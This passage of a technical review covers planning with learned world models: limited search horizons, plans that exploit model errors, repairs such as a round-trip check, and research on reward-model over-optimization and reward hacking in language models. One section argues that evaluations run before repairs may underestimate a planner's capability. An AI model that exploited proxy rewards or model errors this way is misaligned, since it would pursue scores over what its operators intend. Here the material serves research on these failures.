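Enlarging the predictor from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters improved its predictions but did not extend the range. Training it to continue from its own outputs for five steps instead of one extended the range from five steps to ten, but training it for up to 20 steps did not extend the range further. The range was no longer on recordings of real robots than in simulation. V-JEPA 2-AC, the model behind the robot arm, favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead but was close to chance at ten steps, though those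 recordings came from a robot unlike the ones in its training data.

The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly, and scored plans by the true positions of the gripper and the objects. The planner still looked only five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92 percent of episodes when targets were five steps away and 41 percent when they were 20 steps away. With the learned model, it had succeeded in 40 percent at 20 steps, so better prediction could hardly have helped at that distance.

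Planners run into trouble when they judge a short plan by how close it gets to a distant goal. To pick up an object, a gripper may first have to move away from where the object will end up. If the plan ends during this detour, the planner scores the move as a step backwards. Candidate plans also get more similar scores when the goal is distant. In one task, the best random plan scored 40 percent better than the average one when the goal was five steps away, but only 3 percent better at 20 steps.

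More candidates don't fix this. On three tasks where the planner always failed, the researchers raised the number of candidates tenfold, and it still failed in all 60 episodes. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5 percent, so a small improvement is possible.

### Longer rollouts and nearer targets

Looking further ahead helps. When the researchers extended the rollout to 20 steps for a target 20 steps away, the expert's actions beat all 100 random sequences every time. The next table shows the effect on complete tasks for the most consistent encoder, with 320 episodes per row. The planner ran three rounds of CEM and replanned after every control step.

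| Target | Steps looked ahead | Candidates per round | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the finished task | 5 | 100 | 30% |
| Image of the finished task | 30 | 17 | 47% |
| Image of the finished task | 30 | 100 | 52% |
| Subgoal five steps ahead | 5 | 100 | 76% |

The planners in the top two rows use the same amount of computation. Using it for 17 long plans instead of 100 short ones raises the success rate by 17 percentage points, although the search has far fewer plans to choose from. Searching 100 long plans takes six times as much computation and adds another five points. Planners keep most of their success rate without replanning. A planner that never observed the real outcome of its actions succeeded in 23 percent of episodes with a five-step rollout, compared with 30 percent with replanning. With a 30-step rollout, the gap widened to 36 percent against 52 percent.

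Once the rollout is long enough to reach the target, the model's quality begins to matter. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps away, a 20-step rollout raised success with the learned model from 17 to 37 percent, while planning with the exact simulator reached 55 percent on the same budget. Part of this gap may exist because the two planners minimized different objectives.

Nearby subgoals gave the largest improvement. They were frames from an expert's solution to the same episode, so a robot facing a new task would not have them. But the subgoals were not enough on their own, since an untrained predictor with the same subgoals succeeded in 0.8 percent of episodes in an earlier comparison.

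Good proposals can also replace a large search. Another experiment used a network that turns images and instructions directly into actions. The network generated eight candidate action sequences, and the world model picked the one that came closest to the next subgoal. This raised the network's success rate from 65 to 77 percent. On seven tasks where the network had room to improve, the benefit peaked at 16 candidates. On tasks with new objects or movements, success rose only from 2.5 to 6 percent, because the network rarely generated a sequence worth choosing.

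### What the planning cost measures

Even when the goal is within reach, the distance between two representations may be a poor guide to progress on the task. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how far apart pairs of frames are in the representation with how far apart they are in the physical quantities that matter, such as a block's position and angle. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that pairs further apart physically are always further apart in the representation. For LeWorldModel, the correlation was 0.13 on Push-T, 0.18 on Reacher and 0.00 on Cube. It was higher on two navigation tasks, at 0.41 and 0.52.

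Yet the information was there. Simple networks trained to read the physical state from LeWorldModel's representations recovered most of it accurately. Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call metric leverage, the average contribution of one direction in the representation to the squared distance between two frames. It equals twice the variance along that direction:

E[(c_j − c′_j)²] = 2λ_j

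Here c_j and c′_j are the positions of two random frames along direction j, and λ_j is the variance along that direction. A decoder can multiply a faint signal by any factor to recover it, but the planning cost sums the squared differences without rescaling them, so a faint signal barely affects the total.

LeWorldModel encodes each frame as 192 numbers. Suppose they all vary equally and independently, and three of them hold the block's position and angle. A decoder could then read the block's state perfectly, but the block would account for only 3/192, or 1.6 percent, of the average squared distance between two encoded frames. A planner that minimises this distance would mostly be matching other features of the picture.

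Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a misaligned cost can hurt. Take M candidate plans and let ρ be the correlation, across those plans, between distance from the goal in the representation and true distance from the goal. If the model's predictions are exact, the chosen plan's squared true distance exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

2s · √(M(1 − ρ))

where s is the spread of the squared true distances. Prediction errors add a separate term. The limit is loose, but it shows that exact prediction does not make a misaligned cost safe to minimise. It also grows with the number of candidates, so a larger search gets no better guarantee of choosing well among them.

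The proposed remedy, SCALE, changes only the training. It adds a term that rewards the encoder when distances between encoded frames correlate with physical distances, which requires knowing the true physical state during training. With iCEM, a more sample-efficient version of CEM, success averaged over several search budgets rose by 2.5 to 10.2 points on five tasks. A control that instead trained the encoder to make the physical state easy to read out gave less consistent gains, which supports the view that the distances matter, not just the information encoded.

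However, the correlation is an imperfect predictor of planning success. In Fu and Ning's tests, CEM solves 87 percent of Push-T episodes with LeWorldModel, even though Hu and colleagues found a low correlation there. A planner only has to compare outcomes it can reach from one starting point, and the cost function may rank those better than it ranks frames from across the dataset.

Fu and Ning also reshape the representation, but without needing the true physical state. Their training term compares the angle between two actions with the angle between the changes those actions cause in the representation, and penalises any difference. On Cube, MPPI with the retrained model reached 64 percent with 32 candidates and 83 percent with 256. With the original model, it needed 256 candidates to reach 64 percent. The method helped little on Reacher, probably because the same action moves the tip of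 the arm differently depending on the arm's pose.

### What compute can buy, and what hierarchy adds

Extra compute removes some of these limits. It lets a planner evaluate enough candidates that adding more would help little, and run rollouts long enough to reach a goal a few dozen steps away. It does not fix a cost function that gives too little weight to the block. For distant goals, prediction errors also accumulate over the longer rollouts, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

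*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) shows these problems on a longer version of Push-T. An ordinary planner succeeded in 84 percent of episodes when the goal was 25 steps away, 55 percent at 50 steps and 17 percent at 75. At 75 steps, its rollouts covered the whole distance, and it evaluated 20,000 plans per decision, more than twice as many as at 25 steps. More than doubling the size of the model lowered success at 50 steps from 55 to 35 percent.

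The researchers' solution is to plan at two time scales. For the robot arm it works like this:

1. A second world model learns to predict the scene up to four seconds ahead. Its input is a "macro-action", a learned summary of many ordinary actions in four numbers.
2. CEM searches for two macro-actions that should end at the goal photograph.
3. The predicted scene after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal.
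4. A second CEM search uses the ordinary world model to find movements that reach the subgoal. The arm makes the first movement, and both searches start again.

A robot arm using V-JEPA 2-AC as the ordinary model had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, given a single photograph of the desired result. The ordinary planner failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box, although it evaluated 36,000 plans per decision. The two-level planner succeeded in 70 percent of trials with the cup and 60 percent with the box. On Push-T with goals 75 steps away, two-level planning raised the success rate from 17 to 61 percent.

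The ordinary world model was already good enough for much of the task, but the ordinary planner lacked a target close enough to plan toward. When the researchers gave it one extra photograph, showing the gripper at the point where it should grasp the object, its success rate rose from zero to 80 percent for both objects. The two-level planner's remaining failures came mainly from near misses and errors such as misjudged depth, which better models are needed to fix.

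Part of the gain comes from making the search easier. On the hardest of a set of maze tasks, the two-level planner succeeded 83 percent of the time with macro-actions and 37 percent when it had to search over long strings of ordinary actions. Each candidate covers a larger share of a smaller space of plans, so the number of candidates is a poor measure of search strength. On the robot arm, the two-level planner ran its models for about 98,000 steps per decision, less than half the ordinary planner's 216,000.

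A safety margin based on weak search could therefore disappear without any increase in the search budget. The arm might have kept failing to pick up a cup even if the ordinary planner had been tested with more candidates. Changing how the system divides up the task let the arm pick it up immediately, using a low-level world model with the same design and training data.

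## What happens when a planner searches longer against an imperfect world model?

Once a robot planner has considered a few thousand plans per decision, more search usually makes little difference, and on some tasks it makes the planner worse. As the search continues, plans that the world model overrates can replace plans that work.

Tian and colleagues measured this on a task called Wall, in which a simulated agent must go through a door to get from one room to another. They used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a pretrained image encoder would extract from future frames, and planned with CEM, using 300 candidates per round. For each of 148 problems, they ran one search and executed the current plan in the simulator after every round.

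After 11 rounds, the plan reached the goal in 56 percent of the problems. After 30 rounds, the usual setting, it reached the goal in 39 percent, and after 60 rounds, in 28 percent. Over the first 30 rounds, the predicted cost kept falling, but the cost of the outcome in the simulator rose after round 11. In one problem, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

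The decline was much smaller on two tasks where the planner used LeWorldModel. Success fell from a peak of 68 percent to 64 percent after 30 rounds on Cube, and from 80 to 77 percent on TwoRooms. Tripling the number of candidates per round did not significantly improve success on any of the three tasks.

### Counting the problems a planner solves and then loses

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but its execution does not. They propose a test of how often a planner's search ends in such a plan:

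1. Run the planner once on each problem with its usual budget.
2. Execute the plan it has after every round.
3. Count the problems that at least one of these plans solves.
4. Find the share of those problems that the final plan fails. This is the adversarial rate.

They applied the test to 13 combinations of world model, task and planner.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
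|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRooms | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
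| LeWorldModel | TwoRooms | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Seven of the 13 planners lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent. The larger losses occurred with both CEM and MPPI and with all three world models.

The adversarial rate overstates the damage from a long search because it compares the final round with the best of many attempts at each problem. On Wall, CEM with DINO-WM solved 122 problems in at least one round, but only about 83 in its best single round, round 11, and 58 in the final round. Compared with stopping at round 11, the full search therefore lost a net of about 25 problems, rather than the 64 counted by the adversarial rate. On Cube, the net loss was about 9 problems rather than 25.

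*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), a much smaller study, found a similar effect on Push-T. It varied only the number of updates to the plan within a single planning decision. The system succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates, and 7 with 12. In one case, extra updates cut the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. All the changes in outcome came from just one of the eight scenes, so the study can't show how common the effect is.

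### An error in the training data

Four of the seven high rates come from Wall, where Tian and colleagues found a mistake in the released training data. In the video frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. DINO-WM learned both distances, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent's position. CEM found plans that exploit this error with actions that are too large.

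After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent and its adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent. Fine-tuning on the original positions hardly helped, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the additional training.

The worst decline therefore came from an ordinary data error, which the usual checks would not have exposed. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because that data contained the same mistake. The faulty model also solves 88 percent of problems on the standard benchmark for Wall, which stops each search after ten rounds and lets the agent replan. The failures on Cube and Reacher must have another cause, since those tasks use different data.

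### Why the model's own scores miss the bad plans

Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores that might help a system recognise an adversarial plan before acting on it. They used problems that CEM had already solved in an earlier round, and measured how well each score separated later plans that still worked from later plans that failed. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random working one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

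The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Several measures of how unusual the predicted outcome looked did little better, scoring at most 0.63. The planner has already optimised the predicted outcome to resemble the goal, so a bad plan's prediction looks as normal as a good one's. On Cube, 95 percent of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real frame would be.

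The planned actions were only a slightly better clue. On Wall, the share of actions outside the training range scored 0.63, because many of the bad plans contain oversized movements. It scored 0.56 on Cube, where only 3 percent of actions leave that range and the failing plans combine ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts. Limiting every action to the training range raised success on Wall from 39 to 52 percent but lowered it on Cube and TwoRooms.

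In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks such as opening a door. The planning cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when they applied it to the frame the simulator actually reached. When they applied it to the model's prediction of that frame, the AUROC fell to 0.54, barely better than chance, so the problem was in the predictions, not the cost function.

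They also developed a way to tell why a plan failed. They took an action sequence known to solve the task and scored it with the planner's cost function. If it scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search had missed a good plan. Otherwise, the model had scored at least one candidate at least as well as a real solution. On Push-T with DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures were missed plans. On Metaworld, all 67 failures were scoring errors.

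Searching four times as many candidates raised successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, JEPA-WM, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

To check that the model and not the task was responsible, Jia and colleagues kept Push-T the same and stored DINO-WM's predictor with fewer bits per number. Scoring errors accounted for 22 percent of CEM's failures at full precision, 80 percent at 6 bits, and all of them at 3 bits. Whether more search helps on a task therefore probably depends on how accurate the model is.

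### When predicted progress outruns real progress

Planners that use gradient descent can drift in the same way. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot that walks through a maze, guided partly by overhead images. Its world model plans on three time scales, and the planner refines candidate plans with up to 90 gradient steps. The researchers executed plans from 720 saved states after different numbers of steps.

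The robot's real distance from its current subgoal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 gradient steps. Later steps kept lowering the predicted distance but barely changed the real one, which was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

A short calculation explains how this can happen. Let ε(a) be the model's optimism about a plan a, meaning the amount by which the real cost exceeds the predicted cost:

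C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

Each gradient step then moves the plan in this direction:

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

The term −∇C_true(a) moves the plan towards lower real cost, while ∇ε(a) moves it towards actions whose cost the model underestimates more. Once the real cost has nearly stopped improving, the second term can dominate.

The same model may still be good at choosing between finished plans, because that depends on the size of its errors, not their slope. Suppose a plan is a single number a, and the optimism is 0.1 × sin(100a). The error never exceeds 0.1, so the model correctly ranks any two plans whose real costs differ by more than 0.2. But the slope of the error reaches 10, so if the slope of the real cost is only 2, gradient descent can move in the wrong direction.

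Liu and colleagues tested how well the model chooses between plans. At each of 300 saved states, the model ranked eight plans from each of three sources, and the researchers executed every plan.

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | How often the model picked the best of eight | Real error of the chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 gradient steps | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
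| Recorded training data | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| A network trained to propose plans | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Random choice would find the best of eight 12.5 percent of the time, so the model was no better than chance at ranking heavily optimised plans. This comparison is somewhat unfair because each optimised plan was already the result of a search for low predicted cost, so the eight may have been harder to tell apart than plans from the other sources. The model's rankings of proposed plans were far from perfect but still useful. When it chose among 100 proposals without any gradient steps, the average real error was 20.2, lower than after any tested amount of gradient search.

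Evidence is mixed on whether gradient methods exploit a model more than sampling does. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) found a growing gap between predicted and real cost for gradient descent on PointMaze, and practically none for CEM. In the later test, CEM's adversarial rate was also zero on PointMaze, but it was 52 percent on Wall, so its robustness doesn't carry over to every task. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that a planner combining gradients and sampling exploited the model more than planners that only sample.

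### How far ahead to look with an inaccurate model

A planner can also use extra compute to look further ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that planning fewer steps ahead can give better decisions when the model comes from limited data.

They describe the horizon with a discount factor γ. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the planner effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. That is 10 steps for a γ of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. The task has its own discount factor, γ_eval, but the planner may use a smaller one. If the model comes from n observations of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planner's loss compared with perfect planning is at most

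R(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2·S·A·Π / δ) / (2n))

Here R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Π is the number of policies (rules that assign an action to every state) that could be optimal at this γ under some set of dynamics.

The term before the plus sign bounds the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears when γ equals γ_eval. The term after it bounds the loss from model errors, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Suppose R is 1 and γ_eval is 0.99. Planning with a γ of 0.9 can lose up to 90 of a maximum total reward of 100 through short-sightedness. Raising γ to 0.99 removes that loss but multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. These bounds are too loose to pick a horizon for a real robot, but they show why an intermediate horizon is often best.

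The count Π explains the connection with overfitting, in which a system fits chance patterns in its data. A planner that maximizes only the next reward will normally choose the same policy whatever the dynamics are. With a long horizon, almost any policy could be the best one under some dynamics, so errors in the estimated dynamics can change the choice in many more ways.

In experiments on 1,000 small random problems, the best γ was usually below γ_eval and rose as the planner got more data. Jiang and colleagues also tested a tree search with an accurate model but a limited number of simulated paths. An intermediate depth again worked best, and the best depth increased as the search budget rose from 5,000 to 100,000 paths.

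Recent world models show the same pattern. In *ProWorld* (2026), the success rate was 66 percent with a horizon of 3 steps, 78 percent with 5 and 60 percent with 20. *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the horizon of trained systems and found that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8 to 85.8 percent lower than at the usual horizon. In *Certified World Models* (2026), a planner had to swing up a two-link pendulum using a model whose predictions stayed useful for an estimated 82 steps. It did best when it planned 41 steps ahead and never succeeded when it planned 164 or more steps ahead.

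A planner can also fail on distant goals because its planning cost poorly reflects how reachable the goal is, rather than because its model is inaccurate. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), success fell from 94 percent for goals 25 steps away to 26 percent for goals 100 steps away. With a planning cost that better reflected reachability, success was 98 percent at both distances. Better one-step predictions don't guarantee better long plans either. Of the three trained models compared in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the one with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at planning for distant goals. One suggested reason is that its predictions led the planner to commit to near-maximal actions, but three models are too few to establish the cause.

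### Repairs

The simplest repair is early stopping, which ends the search before the plan gets worse. Tian and colleagues chose the stopping round on separate problems, which raised success on Wall from 39 to 56 percent. The gain was four points on Cube, and there was no gain on TwoRooms. Early stopping can preserve a good plan the search has already found, but it doesn't help the search find better ones.

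**Staying near proposed plans.** The planner that Liu and colleagues built starts from plans proposed by a trained network. It improves each one with a few gradient steps on the usual cost plus a penalty for moving away from the proposal:

J(a) = C(a) + (λ/d) · ‖a − a_proposal‖²

Here d is the number of values in the plan and λ, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the anchor. The world model then picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. In the maze, success rose from 67.6 to 89.1 percent with about a twenty-sixth of the planning compute. Too many gradient steps still did some harm. In a test with one of the models, success rose from 84.0 percent with no steps to 94.7 percent with two, then fell to 90.7 percent with twenty.

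Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, also start from proposals. They add a separate network that uses the predicted states to make a second estimate of whether the plan reaches the goal, and they clamp the final actions to the permitted range. Average success on four tasks was 94.8 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for CEM. The method needs a numerical description of the goal as well as a picture. In a smaller test, raising the optimiser's iterations from 10 to 20 lowered average success from 96.5 to 91.0 percent.

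When the model is very unreliable, it may be better to choose actions without it. On new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the robot's current and desired hand position. Executing the average solved 127 of 168 tasks, while using the model to choose among the same 30 sequences solved at most 87. Executing the average also brought the object itself to its goal more often than using the model did. But averaging needs a large collection of similar demonstrations.

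**Reading the actions back.** Tian and colleagues check each plan against its own prediction. Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. If the plan contains a different sum, the plan and the prediction don't fit together, and the planner adds a penalty:

adjusted cost = predicted cost + β · (σ_c / σ_r) · r

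The mismatch r is the average squared difference between the planned and estimated sums. Across the current candidates, σ_c is the spread of the predicted cost and σ_r is the spread of the mismatch. β sets the strength of the penalty. The network estimates only the sum because many sequences of five actions can lead to the same state. An earlier method that tries to recover each action separately can penalise good plans for differences that don't show up in the predicted states.

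This "round-trip check" raised CEM's success from 39 to 76 percent on Wall and from 64 to 79 percent on Cube, without changing the world model. On Wall with JEPA-WM, it raised MPPI's success from 56 to 94 percent. It increased planning time by 0.2 percent on Wall and 3.1 percent on Cube. A more compute-intensive alternative, which penalises plans that five predictors disagree about, reached only 61 percent on Wall.

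Planners with low adversarial rates did not improve significantly with the check, and some did worse. For example, CEM's success rate on Push-T with JEPA-WM fell from 67 to 52 percent. Even with the check, longer search lowered success on Wall, from 76 percent after 30 rounds to 65 percent after 60. On Cube, success rose slightly, from 79 to 82 percent.

Agrawal and colleagues used **adversarial fine-tuning**, which changes the world model instead of the planner. For each recorded step, they looked for the small change to the starting state and action that would most increase the model's prediction error, then trained the model to predict the correct next state despite that change. They compared this with a more obvious remedy, adding the states that the planner's own plans lead to to the training data. The table gives success rates in percent, with replanning.

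| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After adding the planner's own data | After adversarial fine-tuning | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Adding the planner's own data helped only on PointMaze, so missing data can't be the whole problem. Adversarial fine-tuning also made the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions changed. That fits the gradient calculation above, in which the slope of the errors can mislead the planner even when the errors are small.

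Replanning from new observations helps, but only up to a point. *LePlanner* (2026) models each new plan in its own system as leaving a fraction c of the remaining distance to the goal and adding a constant error b, so the distance settles at b/(1 − c). If c is 0.5 and b is 1, the robot ends up about 2 units from the goal however often it replans. On Cube, replanning raised CEM's success from 64 to 70 percent, and replanning with the round-trip check raised it to 81 percent.

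### A brake that repairs can release

A world model's errors about dynamics may offer some protection against a planner with a harmful goal, because stronger search doesn't help if the resulting plans fail in reality. On Wall, CEM reached the other room half as often after 60 rounds as after 11, and it would presumably do no better if its goal were harmful.

This is an inference, because the studies measured planners' success only at harmless tasks. Even if it is right, the brake is unreliable, because six of the 13 planners that Tian and colleagues tested lost almost no problems, and replanning made up for most of the losses on Wall.

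Developers can also easily remove this limit on longer search, and they have good reason to, because it stops useful plans too. For example, the network for the round-trip check trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube. None of these repairs corrects an error in the goal. They make the planner better at reaching whatever goal it has, and they can make a longer search worthwhile again. Someone who tested a system before such a repair could therefore underestimate what it would do afterwards with the same search budget.

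The opposing view is that a failing planner can be dangerous. In a Push-T example from Pham and Bera, CEM found a plan with a lower predicted cost than an expert's, but its largest action was 2.32 times the size of the expert's largest. The failing plans on Wall also used oversized actions, and one failing plan on Cube dropped the cube far from its target. A real arm that moved like this could hit someone or break something, and replanning can't undo an injury. On this view, repairs improve safety because they make the robot do what its operators expect.

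Both views can be right about different systems. The repair reduces the main danger from an arm with a sensible goal, which is erratic movement, but it also removes an obstacle for a capable planner with a harmful goal. Limits on force and speed can make erratic movements less dangerous without making a longer search more effective. They can't prevent every bad plan, though, since most of the actions in Cube's failing plans were within the normal range.

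## Does harder optimization do more damage when the goal itself is wrong?

A better world model cannot correct a wrong goal. Whether more search does more damage depends on the proxy objective. In many experiments, the real outcome improves at first with more optimization, and in some it later gets worse while the proxy score keeps rising. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models and from networks trained by trial and error, so it applies to robot planners only by analogy.

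### A large model in place of human judges

Developers train the networks that score language-model answers, called reward models, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. To find out how far selection by such a score can go before quality suffers, people would have to judge a huge number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by letting a large reward model stand in for the people:

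1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" model.
2. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.
4. They optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

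They optimized either with best-of-N or with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. With each method, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also gave it a high score. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a below-average gold score. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

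Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each method. Let D be the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the original model's answers, and let d be its square root. The average gold score, measured from the unoptimized model, is then

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization pulls it back down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000 well.

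### Where the true score peaks

The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. The table also shows a better proxy, with β at 0.15.

| Answers drawn | d | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
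| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 1.14 | 1.67 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.89 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Lowering β by a quarter moves the peak from about 1,400 answers to about 180,000. The decline after the peak is slow, because the divergence D of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. Even with the worse proxy, which has the higher β, it would take about 200 billion answers to cancel the whole gain. In reinforcement learning without a penalty on divergence, by contrast, D grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

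In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that the danger depends more on the amount of selection and the quality of the proxy than on the ability of the system that proposes candidates.

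Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. They say the main limit of their method is that the gold model only approximates what people want, so their curves would not show over-optimization caused by bad labels.

### What later work confirmed and revised

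These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. The earlier study had left unclear how the peak gold score depends on the number of labelled comparisons, M. In the new experiments, the peak score grew roughly with the square root of ln M as M rose from 600 to 300,000, even when noise reversed a third of the labels.

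They also prove an upper limit, in a simplified model where true quality follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(D, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once D passes the second term, further optimization cannot raise the limit. For best-of-N, D grows with ln N, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. By this rule, a search a hundred times larger is worth running only if its objective is based on about a hundred times as many comparisons.

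Other work has revised the idea that true reward must rise and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "reward hacking" for a fall in true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising, which they saw in some runs with small proxies. They also present a theorem called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", under which true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. The theorem allows steady improvement, so its name overstates the result.

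The theorem is also too strong as stated. Rank answers by proxy score from u = 0 (lowest) to u = 1 (highest), and suppose that true quality at rank u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The average quality under best-of-N then rises to 0.55 at N = 4, falls to 0.45 at N = 25 and climbs to 0.92 at N = 1,000. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker rule, that the curve of average quality against N can have no more turns than the curve of true quality against rank. An operator who sees quality rise or fall as the budget grows therefore can't be sure that the trend will continue.

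Gui and colleagues also tested how common the problem is, using 13 reward models on five tasks with up to 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming task, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than the average answer. With one of these six reward models, correctness peaked when choosing the highest-scoring of two answers and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by 32 answers. With three others, choosing by score lowered correctness from the start, and the highest-scoring of 32 answers was correct 7.6 to 17.1 points less often than a random one. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can also fail this way.

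In mathematics, by contrast, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline up to 256 answers when the reward models saw questions and answers in the usual format. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise and fall on one of their two benchmarks, a set of school arithmetic problems called GSM8K, so the reward model evidently matters as well as the task. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) also reports the effect in beam search, a form of search over partial answers.

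### Thresholds in behaviour

Average scores can hide a change in what a system does. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks by reinforcement learning in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's COVID restrictions, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and checked how the networks scored on the true reward they intended. Their main measure of capability was network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

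| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
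| COVID | No weight on political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

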